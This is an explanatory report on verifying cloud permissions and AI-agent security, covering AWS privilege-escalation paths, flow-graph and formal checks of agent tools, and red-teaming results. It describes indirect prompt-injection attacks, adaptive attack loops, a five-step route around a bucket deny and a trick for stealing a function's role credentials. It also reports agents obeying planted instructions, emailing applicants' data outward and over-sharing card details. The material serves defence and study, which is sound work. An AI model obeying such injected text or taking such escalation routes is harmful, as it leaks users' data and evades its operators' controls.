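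Neither result settles the question for AWS. Harrison and colleagues showed that no single program works for every protection system, and that some particular systems have no such program, but it doesn't follow that AWS is one of them. They also point out that any real system limits how many objects it can hold, which makes the question decidable, though not necessarily quick to answer. The fast take-grant test doesn't apply directly to AWS either. Taking on an AWS role is much like "take", but the take-grant rules have no equivalent of AWS's explicit denies, conditions and name patterns.

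Li and Tripunitara (2005), in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, give an algorithm that decides safety for one well-known scheme in which users can pass on rights to what they own. Its running time grows with the cube of the input's size. They dispute the common belief that safety is undecidable in all such schemes. They also correct the 1976 paper's advice to delete trusted subjects from the table before the analysis, because a trusted subject that starts nothing harmful may still serve as an intermediary. If the shop's engineers left out the reporting role because they trust it, their results would omit the helpdesk agent's route, which would still exist in their account.

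### A search through a bank's accounts

Shevrin and Margalit built a tool that keeps much of AWS's detail and limits the length of the search instead. They illustrate the problem with a role called dept2/Admin, which manages the roles of one department. Its policy allows role-related actions on any role whose name begins with "dept2/", except dept2/Admin itself. A storage bucket called "classified" has a policy that lets roles whose names begin with "dept1/" read its files and explicitly denies everyone else.

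A check of single requests would correctly find that dept2/Admin can't read the files. Someone who has stolen its credentials can still get to them in five steps:

1. Create a new role with a name that begins with "dept2/".
2. Give the new role a policy that allows every action on storage buckets.
3. Take on the new role.
4. Delete the bucket's policy, and with it the "deny".
5. Read the files.

AWS permits all of these steps. The fourth step also takes access away, because it deletes the statement that let the first department read the files.

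To find such sequences, the tool uses bounded model checking. It describes the state of the organisation at each moment, including which policies an attacker has changed or deleted and whose credentials the attacker holds. It then writes a formula for a route of a given length k:

```
start(s0) and step(s0, s1) and ... and step(s(k-1), sk) and target(sk)
```

Here "step" means that AWS would permit the action and that the next state is its result. A solver looks for values that make the formula true. If it finds some, those values describe the attack. If there are none, the tool looks for a route one step longer.

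Several simplifications keep the formulas manageable. The tool assumes that an attacker who can rewrite a policy makes it as permissive as possible, so it doesn't have to work out the new policy's text. New roles and other resources come from a fixed number of spare slots, which avoids the endless creation in the 1976 proof. The tool also doesn't model network addresses. It assumes that the attacker meets any address condition on an "allow" and that a "deny" with an address condition doesn't apply. Finally, it represents names as yes-or-no variables, one for each pattern in the policies. With this encoding, the tool ran on a laptop and found planted five-step routes in accounts with 200 to 700 resources in under 40 seconds, while a version that used text instead hit the 20-minute limit every time.

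A security team at a large financial institution then tried the tool on real configurations that had not yet gone into production. The organisation had about 100 accounts, with around 300 relevant resources in each. The engineers mostly wanted to know who could read or write particular files and message queues. Of their 141 queries, 99 returned at least one route. About 60% of the routes had a single step, and some of those gave the principal access it was supposed to have. Only two routes had five steps.

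In one finding, someone had apparently copied a policy from another account without changing all the account numbers. Its "deny" still applied to a role in the old account, so it didn't block the role of the same name in the new one. Changing a single policy was usually enough to close most of the routes to a target.

Shevrin and Margalit estimate that about half of the findings needed fixing. They count every route of two or more steps as a real attack, which accounts for roughly 40% of the findings, and add some of the single-step ones. A bank might reasonably accept a few of these, for instance where the starting principal is already a senior administrator. The trial was also not fully independent, since Shevrin worked at Citi and the two thank Citi's cloud security engineers for the data. The claim that the routes were real is better supported. Shevrin and Margalit replayed the attacks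 they found as scripts in a test environment on AWS, and they report that all the trial's results were correct.

The 42 empty results are weaker evidence. The tool stopped at ten steps, a limit that its designers call arbitrary, so it would have missed an eleven-step route. The round-by-round calculation stops only when no further step can add anything, whereas a search that stops at a depth limit shows only that there is no route within that limit. Bounded model checking can include an extra test, k-induction, which checks whether a long enough run of safe steps guarantees that the next is safe too. If it succeeds, the search can end with a proof for routes of any length. Shevrin and Margalit left this test out to concentrate on finding attacks. They report that the targets in the 42 cases were unreachable, but advise further examination of any query that returns nothing.

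They describe their formal model as "neither complete" nor "sound", but they don't use these words in line with the earlier definition of soundness. By incomplete they mean that the model leaves out some AWS features that an attacker could exploit, so the tool can miss routes, and by unsound they mean that its simplifications can produce false alarms. The missing features are the bigger problem for someone who wants to rule out access, because even a successful k-induction proof would cover only the kinds of step included in the model.

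### Attack graphs

Most security teams look for routes with a simpler tool, the attack graph. It shows principals and resources as points, with an arrow from one to another wherever controlling the first lets an attacker control or access the second. Teams find a route by following the arrows, much as in the take-grant test.

Principal Mapper, or PMapper, finds routes of several steps in AWS. Its entry in the Python package index, PyPI, describes a graph of an account's principals, meaning its users and roles. When someone asks whether a principal can take an action, PMapper checks that principal's permissions and then those of every other principal it could become. If a role isn't allowed to read a file but can take on a second role that is, PMapper reports the route. NCC Group, the security firm that publishes the tool, explains that it evaluates the policies locally, without calling AWS's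 simulation service.

BloodHound became popular for analysing Active Directory, Microsoft's directory of an organisation's users, groups and computers. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026), tools like it have made this sort of analysis standard practice in large companies. The arrows in BloodHound's graph represent relationships such as membership of a group, administrator rights on a computer, or a user's active session there. For example, a junior employee might belong to a group that administers a computer where a senior administrator is logged in. Each of these three relationships looks ordinary on its own, but together they may let the employee, or anyone with the employee's password, take over the administrator's session.

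In July 2026 SpecterOps, BloodHound's developer, extended the commercial version to AWS. *Attack Path Management Comes to AWS* (SpecterOps, 2026) lists more than 20 types of resource and over 150 kinds of relationship. The company says that false alarms are close to zero, but gives no measurements. The first release covers functions, roles and storage buckets. It doesn't yet cover Bedrock, Amazon's service for running language models, and DynamoDB, Amazon's database service, isn't listed. For the helpdesk agent, the graph might therefore show the step to the reporting role but not the customer table beyond it.

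A plain graph also has trouble with steps that depend on several conditions, because each arrow has only one starting point. A Datalog rule can require any number of conditions, including some that involve different principals. The graph also has no point for a role that doesn't exist yet, such as the one dept2/Admin is about to create. SpecterOps handles some of these cases by treating certain permissions, such as attaching a policy, as equivalent to administrator access.

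Other tools search directly for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal. *CloudLens* (2024) does this with a program called a planner, which found a six-step plan in one test configuration. A user could take on one role and use it to take on a second, which had permission to attach policies and so made unrestricted access possible. All these tools depend on their list of possible steps, and *TAC* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) needed 219 templates to cover AWS. *ATAG* (2025) builds on MulVAL to extend the approach to AI agents.

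### The helpdesk agent's reach set

The shop's engineers can calculate their agent's reach set by hand. Three rules cover its access inside the cloud account:

```
canRead(R)    if  actAs(P) and P may read R
canChange(F)  if  actAs(P) and P may change F
actAs(Q)      if  canChange(F) and actAs(P) and P may run F
                  and F runs under Q
```

The third rule concerns functions. Shevrin and Margalit explain that an attacker can replace a function's code with a few lines that return the credentials of the role the function runs under. Whoever runs the function receives those credentials in the reply and can then send requests as that role.

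The calculation starts with the helpdesk role and the parcel carrier's token:

| Round | What the agent gains | How |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ticket files, refunds up to the limit, the reporting function's code, any host on the internet, and the carrier's systems as far as the token permits | directly, through its role, tools, network settings and token |
| 2 | the reporting role | by replacing the function's code and running it |
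| 3 | the customer database | by reading it under the reporting role |
| 4 | nothing new | |

Assuming the reporting role has no other useful permissions, the fourth round adds nothing and the calculation stops. The reach set includes the customer database. The agent can reach it without breaking any access rule, and the solver's earlier proof still holds because the helpdesk role itself never reads the table.

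The calculation stops at the carrier's systems because the snapshot doesn't show what the token permits, but the agent may be able to go further. The table also assumes that the agent can send any request its role allows. If the harness uses the role only to fetch tickets, the language model may be unable to change the function's code, but the policies alone can't show that.

The engineers can use the same calculation to test a repair. If they remove the agent's permission to run the function but leave its permission to change the code, the third rule no longer applies, and the result no longer includes the reporting role or the database. That result would be wrong if the shop also runs the function on a nightly schedule to compile the sales figures. The agent's new code would then run under the reporting role, and it could read the database and write the records wherever that role is allowed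 to. The rule was too narrow because it should apply whenever the function runs after the agent has changed it, no matter who runs it.

Removing the permission to change the code closes both routes. The first round then yields the tickets, the refunds, the internet hosts and the carrier's systems, and the second round adds nothing. With the corrected rule, this result proves that no sequence of requests inside the account leads from the helpdesk role to the customer database, for as long as the snapshot matches the real account.

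## Can an agent's tools and data flows be checked in the same way?

After the repair, the helpdesk agent can no longer reach the customer database, but it still reads tickets that strangers write and can send a web request to any host. A customer could write a ticket telling the agent to collect other customers' tickets and send them to an outside address. AWS would allow every step, because access policies can't refer to the text that led to a request. To account for that text, researchers draw a different graph showing how text and data move between an agent's inputs, its tools, its memory and any other agents it calls.

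### Drawing the graph

In such a graph, an arrow from A to B means that something in A can reach B or influence what B does. Some arrows come straight from configuration, such as the list of tools that the harness offers. Others are hidden in the code. Developers usually build agents with a framework, a library that supplies the agent's main loop. They register a tool with the framework, which calls it later, so their own code never contains the call. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) modelled these hidden calls for eight frameworks to find agents that could loop forever. Its analyser flagged 74 such loops in 6,549 code repositories, and manual review confirmed 68.

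The language model is harder to represent. The usual method, taint analysis, marks data from an untrusted source and follows it through a program's variables. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that this fails for agents because text can influence a language model's output without being copied into it. A ticket from an angry customer might lead to a larger refund even though none of its words appear in the refund request. Text can also enter the agent's memory and affect a later session. Their tool, NeuroTaint, looks for such influence and found more of the flows in 400 test scenarios than an earlier tracker did.

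A cruder approach assumes that anything the language model reads can influence anything it outputs. *Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?*, a practitioner's blog post, describes this as treating the model as a process that may return any string at every step. Like Miller and Shapiro's worst case for programs, this approach can't miss an influence that passes through the model, but it reports many that never occur in practice.

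### From a ticket to a web request

A second post on the same blog, *Datalog for Agent Security Analysis*, shows how to search the graph. In its example, five agents can delegate to each other and have three or four tools each. The graph has only about 20 points and 35 arrows, but well over a hundred paths lead from the entry point to something sensitive, and two Datalog rules cover all of them.

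For the helpdesk agent, suppose that the harness also keeps a file of notes between sessions. The facts are then:

```
edge(ticket, model)        edge(model, refundTool)
edge(model, webRequest)    edge(model, notes)
edge(notes, model)
```

Here "model" is the language model. The rules, adapted from the post, define a flow that meets no check on the way:

```
flows(A, B)  if  edge(A, B) and not checked(B)
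flows(A, C)  if  edge(A, B) and not checked(B) and flows(B, C)
```

The engineers ask whether `flows(ticket, webRequest)` holds. Under the first rule, the arrow from the language model to the web request gives `flows(model, webRequest)`. Under the second, the arrow from the ticket to the language model extends this to `flows(ticket, webRequest)`. Whoever writes a ticket may therefore be able to influence where a request goes and what it contains. The same derivation works for every other ticket the agent can read, so the request can also include private text from those tickets. The notes form a cycle with the language model, but the program still stops, as the reach set calculation does.

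Suppose the engineers now put a program between the language model and the network that accepts only approved hosts:

```
remove:  edge(model, webRequest)
add:     edge(model, hostCheck)    edge(hostCheck, webRequest)
         checked(hostCheck)
```

Neither rule allows a step into `hostCheck`, so `flows(ticket, webRequest)` is no longer derivable. If the parcel tool also fetches any tracking link it receives, the graph needs arrows from the language model to that tool and from the tool to the web request. With those arrows added, `flows(ticket, webRequest)` is derivable again through the parcel tool.

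Datalog treats anything it can't derive as false, so if the engineers forget to record a check, they get a false alarm, but if they leave out an arrow, the results can miss a real path without any warning. The query also doesn't test whether the check behind the label `checked` is adequate. A host check that approves a public file-sharing site would satisfy the rules and still let the tickets leak.

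### What no checker can decide

Shi and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every possible agent, whether any input could make the agent generate a sequence of actions that violates a fixed set of permissions. This theorem may seem to rule out this kind of analysis.

The proof supposes that a perfect checker exists. For any program M and any input w, we can write an agent instructed to ignore everything from outside, simulate M on w, and delete the root directory if and only if M halts. The permission set forbids the deletion, so the checker would classify this agent as unsafe exactly when M halts on w. It would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. Harrison and colleagues used much the same argument in 1976, but in their proof the access rules carry out the computation instead of the agent.

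The argument applies only to agents that can run a computation of any length. Shi and colleagues cite work showing that agents with external memory can do this in principle. As with the 1976 result, a fixed limit on steps and storage makes the question decidable, but finding the answer could require trying an astronomical number of inputs.

A more useful way around the theorem is to check which actions the system will carry out, because the theorem concerns only the actions an agent generates. Suppose the shop ran the agent from the proof under the helpdesk role. The agent asks to delete the root directory if and only if M halts, but the system blocks the request because the role has no such permission. The directory stays intact either way, so nobody has to know whether M halts. The theorem therefore doesn't limit reach set calculations, which never predict what the agent will choose. It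 also rules out only a checker that is right about every agent, so a checker that sometimes raises a false alarm or returns "unknown" is still possible.

Shi and colleagues conclude that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents whose behaviour is probabilistic. That conclusion is stronger than the theorem supports, but it fairly describes what happens within an agent's permissions, as their example of the email-reading agent showed.

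They extend the argument to systems that evaluate each action in its current context. A command that lists files looks harmless but may come just before one that deletes them all, and foreseeing this would require simulating the agent's future. But if deletion is forbidden, a gate can refuse the delete command when it arrives, without having to predict it. The difficult cases are those where every step is allowed and only the combination does harm. A gate can catch some of these by recording earlier steps.

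### What the new tools prove and assume

Work from 2025 and 2026 puts the check in different places, and a pass has a different meaning in each.

| Approach | When it runs | What a pass establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis of code and workflow graphs | before deployment | the code or graph contains none of the patterns or paths searched for | the extracted graph includes every step the agent can take |
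| Authorization at the tool boundary | before each tool call | this call obeys the written policy | every call passes the gate, with correct labels and tool descriptions |
| Machine-checked enforcement layer | proof before deployment, enforcement at run time | no sequence of requests gets a forbidden action through the layer | every effect passes through the layer, and the policy matches what its owner wants |

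*Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes a scanner of the first kind. Within each function, the scanner traces data from untrusted inputs, such as the arguments that a language model supplies, to dangerous operations, such as running text as code. It also reads configuration files for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and looks for exposed credentials and overly broad file access. On the team's own benchmark of 42 known flaws, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. Semgrep, a general-purpose scanner, found 10.

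Agent Audit doesn't follow data from one function to another, so it could miss a case where one function reads a ticket and another runs part of it as code. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLens*, tried Agent Audit on Langflow, an application for building agents, and could confirm none of the tool's findings. Their own tool, which derives possible attack paths from a graph and then runs the agent to see which ones work, found 11 flaws in Langflow.

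*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) gives exhaustive answers to narrower questions. The program extracts workflow graphs from four agent frameworks and marks each step as a tool, a language model call, a human approval and so on. To check that a person must approve every use of a sensitive tool, it deletes the approval steps from the graph and searches from the entry point. If the search still reaches the tool, some path avoids approval. Such a check takes about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps. The program can also check rules about order, such as that a review must follow every drafted email. On one workflow, it found a violation of that rule that ten random simulated runs had missed.

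The team wrote the 18 test workflows itself, so the results don't show how common such defects are in real agents. The extraction is also fragile. For one framework, the program recognises an approval step by the word "human" in its name. A review step with another name causes a false alarm. More dangerously, a step called "humanize_reply" would presumably pass as an approval.

*AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds a graph with arrows between tools instead of between steps. It first pairs tools whose output and input types are compatible, then asks a language model whether one tool's output would make sense as the other's input. In a manual check, 301 of the 312 arrows were correct, and another 20 were missing. Most of the missing arrows involved dependencies or data formats that the tools' descriptions didn't mention. AgentRaft uses the graph to choose what to test, so it doesn't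 test a route if the arrow for it is missing.

#### Checks before each call

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2027), in *FAVA*, put an SMT solver between the agent and its tools. A language model first turns the task description into a structured list of permissions, data sources and labels such as "secret". An ordinary program converts this list into a graph, and the system adds what the agent does as the session goes on. Labels spread along the arrows unless a trusted operation, such as redaction, removes them. Before each action with an outside effect, the solver checks rules like this one:

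```
for every step v:  not (v carries "secret" and v may send to the network)
```

The solver usually returns a result in under a millisecond. Its guarantee covers only the graph, so if the language model misses a label at the start, the solver may approve a leak. The system also blocks actions that break no rule if the task looks sensitive or ambiguous.

In 801 test cases, FAVA blocked 98.9% of the actions it should have blocked and allowed 57.7% of the harmless ones. The 57.7% figure depends heavily on which tests are included. On the two larger benchmarks, which consist of task descriptions in ordinary language, FAVA allowed only 3 of 72 harmless actions. A gate that refused everything would have matched its accuracy on one of them (84.4%) and beaten it on the other (92.6% against 90.8%). Nearly all the harmless actions it allowed came from two smaller sets, and in the larger of those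 the benchmark supplied the evidence about each action. The experiment is much stronger evidence for the solver than for the translation from ordinary language.

*Agenra* (Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) avoids that translation by having developers write the policy themselves. In one example, an agent may send the public parts of a private report to Alice once. The gate checks that the text came from the approved redaction step, that the address came from the company directory, and that the agent hasn't already tried to send it, successfully or not. The core of the gate is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks proofs about programs.

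The same work shows how easily a change to such a policy can go wrong. Suppose a policy lists permission to delete file B once, then permission to delete file A once, and the gate uses the first permission that fits. If someone widens the first permission to cover either file, an agent that deletes A first uses up that permission, and its request to delete B then fails. The agent can also now delete A twice. In a set of 51 policy changes, Agenra's checks certified all 21 that kept the existing workflows intact and none of the 30 that broke one. The checks don't establish that a change is safe. For example, raising the limit on sending keeps every workflow intact but permits a second email. The proofs also assume that calls arrive one at a time, that tools do only what developers have declared, and that the Python code around the core is correct.

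Amazon does something similar in AgentCore, its service for running agents, where a gateway checks tool calls against policies written in Cedar. A Cedar policy can refuse a refund above a certain amount, because the amount is part of the request. It can't check whether a stranger's ticket prompted the refund unless another component records that and passes it along.

#### A proof about the layer itself

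All these gates are programs, so they can have bugs. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) proves that PocketFlow, a small agent framework, enforces its policy. Moon and Varshney use Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no body that may return any action of the permitted types. Dafny then has to show that the framework obeys the policy for every such action. PocketFlow has only four types of action. The policy lets the agent read files only inside its workspace and call only listed tools, and it limits the number of steps. Dafny checked each part in one to three seconds.

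The proof makes no assumption about the language model, so it still holds for the actions it covers if the model becomes more capable. It does assume that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. Moon and Varshney point out that a single general-purpose tool, such as a command shell, removes most of the benefit, because the proof then shows only that the agent used the shell as permitted.

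They also found that a proof can succeed without protecting anything. They had language models write the formal specifications, and some of the models could see the framework's code. When a standard template had no field for a sensitive action, these models left the nearest field empty. A rule such as "every recorded action is on the list" is then true because no actions are recorded. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specifications passed three automatic tests meant to catch bad ones.

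### Separating the plan from the data

The gates above let untrusted text influence the language model and then restrict the result. Another approach keeps the text away from the part that decides what to do. Willison proposed the pattern in 2023. A privileged language model sees only the trusted request and plans the actions, while a quarantined one processes untrusted text and has no tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, has the privileged model write its plan as a short program. For a ticket about a late parcel, the plan might be:

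```
ticket = read_ticket(4512)
order  = quarantined_model("Find the order number", ticket)
status = look_up_parcel(order)
send_reply(ticket, status)
```

The privileged model writes all four lines before the ticket is read, so nothing in the ticket can add a web request. But the ticket can still contain someone else's order number, which would expose that person's delivery details. CaMeL therefore also tags each value with its origin and checks a policy at every tool call, for example that the order belongs to the customer who wrote the ticket.

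According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), tagging data is not enough for every plan if the tags don't also track how data affects the choice between branches. Suppose the plan is "if the ticket shows that the parcel is lost, refund 50". The number 50 carries no warning tag because it comes from the trusted plan, but the ticket's contents determine whether the agent pays it.

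The separation reduces the number of tasks agents complete. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues measured this in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), using five language models on 112 professional tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, in which one agent delegates work to four others. When every agent used CaMeL, the success rate fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest language models. A plan written in advance can't adapt to what a tool returns, so the team first had to add a full description of every tool's output. They also ran CaMeL without any data policies, so the figures measure only the effect of the separation, and a deployment with strict policies would probably complete even fewer tasks. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) reports only a modest drop, on a different benchmark, for FIDES, a more flexible design that tracks labels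 while the agent plans.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that CaMeL's guarantee for a single agent doesn't extend to a group of agents. In their demonstration, one agent reads job applications from a database, a second coordinates the work and a third sends messages. An attacker has planted an instruction in the database. The first two agents correctly treat it as data. The coordinator then includes a summary of the applications in its request to the third agent, which trusts the whole request and emails the applicants' details to an outside address. The remedy is to give each agent separate channels for instructions and data, and a program that stops tool output from entering the instruction channel. This lowered performance by another 3.2 points on average.

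### Plans, tools and permitted harm

Some tasks don't fit a fixed plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) concludes that the two-model pattern can't solve tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the required steps. Much of the helpdesk agent's work is like this, since the ticket determines whether the agent should issue a refund, give a delivery date or reset a password. The shop could write one plan with a branch for each common request. An attacker could still choose the branch but couldn't add a new one, and unusual requests would have to go to a person.

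Workflow graphs have a related weakness, because some frameworks let an agent add steps or other agents while it runs. Xavier and colleagues warn that their results may no longer hold after such a change unless somebody repeats the check. A plan written as a program is easier to handle because it can be checked after the language model writes it and before anything runs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) adds this kind of static check to CaMeL, which otherwise evaluates its policies only when the plan reaches each tool call.

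Every method here also depends on knowing what the tools do. If the parcel tool keeps a copy of each query on a public page and its description omits this, a graph drawn from the description will have no arrow to that page, and a gate that relies on the description will let private data through. The shop may find the problem by testing the tool or reading its code, but it may not be able to do either if another company runs the tool.

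Harm through permitted actions is even harder to find, because there may be no forbidden step to look for. In one of AgentRaft's cases, a user asked an agent to email an auditor the date and amount of a payment. The agent read the transaction record and also sent the card number and security code. It was allowed to read the record and send the email, and no attacker was involved. Lin and colleagues found this kind of unnecessary disclosure in 347 of the 608 tool sequences they tested. The exact proportion is uncertain, because they built the four test agents themselves, though from real tools, and a panel of language models judged which data was necessary.

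Stricter gates don't necessarily lead to safe, useful work. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of specification, verification and enforcement for agents. In one of them, a gate blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from one benchmark, and the review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low. It also identifies writing the rules as the main bottleneck. On one benchmark, when language models translated requirements from ordinary language into a formal planning language, only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning.

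### Graph queries or full proofs

*Can Formal Methods Apply to Agent Security?* argues that graph queries suit most organisations better than full proofs. Agents and their tools change often, and a team can rerun a query after every change. The dangerous paths also tend to come from mismatched assumptions between components, which are hard to specify in advance. For example, one agent may pass personal data to another that can post in public. A proof that assumes the language model could output anything may also produce attack paths that no real model would follow, and somebody has to sort these from the real flaws.

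The post on Datalog adds that a query checks for known dangerous patterns and doesn't prove that all bad states are absent. But if a Datalog program finds no path from the ticket to the web request, it has checked every path in the graph, which amounts to a proof that the graph contains no such path. This proof is weaker than Moon and Varshney's result mainly because nobody has proved that the graph matches the software.

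The practitioner thinks the case for full proofs is stronger in high-assurance settings with strict compliance rules. Full proofs are also more practical for small components, and Moon and Varshney could finish theirs because PocketFlow has so few types of action. In the shop, the refund tool is the obvious candidate because it does one thing, its rules rarely change and a mistake costs money. But its present rule limits only the size of each refund. Even if the engineers proved that the tool follows this rule, an agent acting on a malicious ticket could pay out the maximum a thousand times, so they would need to add a limit on the total before starting the proof.

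## How does red-teaming discover what an agent can be made to do?

A proof about the helpdesk agent's refund tool could establish that no refund exceeds the limit, but not whether a customer with a false complaint can talk the agent into paying a refund, because that depends on how the language model responds to the ticket. The practical way to find out is to write hostile tickets, run the agent on them and check which refunds it paid.

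### How an exercise works

A red team first picks a harmful outcome that would leave a trace in the system's records, such as a payment or a deleted file. It then finds a place where an outsider could put text that the agent will read, writes text there, and runs the agent on an ordinary task.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition with 41 scenarios of this sort. In one of them, a user asks an assistant to check the inbox for urgent messages, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email. The attack succeeds if the assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. An email assistant needs permission to mark messages as read, so an access policy would probably not stop the attack.

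Attacks like this are indirect prompt injections, because the text reaches the agent through material it handles for someone else. In a direct attack, the attacker is the user. The helpdesk case falls between the two, because the attacker writes the ticket and the agent is supposed to respond to it.

Most attempts fail, so the attacker looks at what the agent did, changes the text and tries again. Sometimes the same text works on a later run, because a language model's output varies.

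The team also needs a way to tell whether an attack has succeeded. In 39 of the 41 scenarios, a program compared the agent's tool calls with the harmful call the attack was meant to trigger. In 34, a language model graded the agent's final reply, and an attack counted as successful only if the reply did not reveal it. The tools in the tool-use scenarios were simulated, so a match there shows that the agent made the request but not that a real system would have carried it out. A company that tests its own agent can check the real effect, for instance in the payment records of a test account.

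### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

The easiest test to run replays a fixed set of attacks. AgentDojo, a public test suite from ETH Zurich, has four simulated settings, including an office and a bank, where an agent comes across planted instructions during ordinary tasks. Anyone can rerun such a suite after an update or use it to compare language models. But the attacks are usually older than the system being tested, and its developers may have trained it to resist them.

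*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the best language models at resisting AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on other office tasks they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three settings. The model is long out of date, but the comparison is still useful because only the attacks changed.

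Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, did something similar to 12 published defences, most of which had reported success rates near zero for attackers. For each defence, the team chose the attack method that it expected to work best. The automated methods all run a loop of roughly this form:

```
repeat until the budget runs out:
    propose new versions of the best texts so far
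    run the system on each of them
    score how close each run came to the harmful outcome
    keep the texts with the best scores
```

In one version, a language model suggests the changes. In another, the attacking model also learns from the scores, so its suggestions improve as the attack goes on.

Most of the defences failed against the adaptive search. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of the input, held AgentDojo's fixed attacks to a success rate of about 1%, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. For MetaSecAlign, a language model trained to ignore injected instructions, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a separate detector that screens the input, did better than most, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the same tool calls appear. The search beat it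 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know how MELON worked, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

Some of the increase comes from persistence, since an adaptive attacker gets many tries at each case. Nasr and colleagues also allowed a lot of computation and let some attacks see a detector's confidence score, which a real attacker may not have. They were testing whether the defences could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. All 12 defences are designed to make a language model resist an attack or to detect the attack in time. None takes away any of the agent's access, so the results don't apply to permissions that engineers have removed.

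People are still valuable as attackers. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke all of a selected set of scenarios, while the automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favours people, because a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it.

AI4I (2026) found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive attacks in tests of jailbreaks, which are a user's attempts to get a language model to produce forbidden content. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, succeeded in at most 0.2% of about 50,000 attempts against each language model. Almost all the successes came from an attacking model that rewrote its prompt after a refusal, and it usually needed only one or two rewrites.

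### Two large competitions

Gray Swan, a security company, has hosted two large competitions in which people attacked agents for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers one that ran for a month in spring 2025. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 language models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts made an agent break its rules, and participants eventually got every language model to show every type of harmful behaviour.

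Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, where indirect attacks succeeded 36.8% of the time and direct ones 4.2%. These rates are per user session. The 62,000 successes are about 3.4% of all attempts.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the best attacks and replayed them against 19 language models. A single query produced a violation for 20% to 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten queries were enough for nearly all of them on most models. All of these attacks had already worked on some agent, so someone who already has a good collection needs roughly ten queries, and a beginner would probably need many more.

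The competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe was smaller but used newer language models and had the stricter rule about hiding the attack. Its 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 language models, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every language model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

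Neither competition found that more capable language models were reliably harder to attack. Attacks that succeeded on one model often worked on others. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks developed against more resistant models were particularly likely to work on less resistant ones, but not the other way round. A red team with limited time might therefore start with attacks that have worked on a resistant model.

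Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to attacks within a single turn, which seems too strong. They have a good reason for the claim, since participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which tool call to produce, and real attackers seldom know so much. But the rates average over many weak attempts, and a few skilled participants contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. An attacker as skilled as those few would probably succeed more often than the average.

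### Success rates in 2026

AI developers publish some of their own red-teaming results in system cards, the reports that accompany new language models. The most useful results give the success rate for several numbers of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* report these figures for Anthropic's language models:

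| Language model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, general test | not given | 5.5% after 15 |
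| Opus 5, general test | not given | 2.0% after 15 |

It might seem possible to calculate the later figures from the rate for one attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

```
1 - (1 - p)^n
```

With p = 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for 10 attempts, close to the measured 33.6%. For 100 attempts it gives 99%, but the measured figure was 63%, probably because some cases give way quickly while others resist almost every attempt. CAISI's older tests fit this explanation. Five harmful tasks had an average success rate of 57% on one attempt and only 80% after 25, although the formula would predict near certainty, and some tasks succeeded far more often than others. A red team therefore has to measure the rate for repeated attempts, and should report it separately for each harmful outcome.

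The attack success rate also depends heavily on the test. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the public competition and in 4.7% of single attempts with very strong attacks. Anthropic also tested the model in a web browser, using an automated attacker that combined known techniques. Those attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone and 1.4% of the time with improved safeguards around it. These results can all be correct, but none is a general attack success rate for Opus 4.5.

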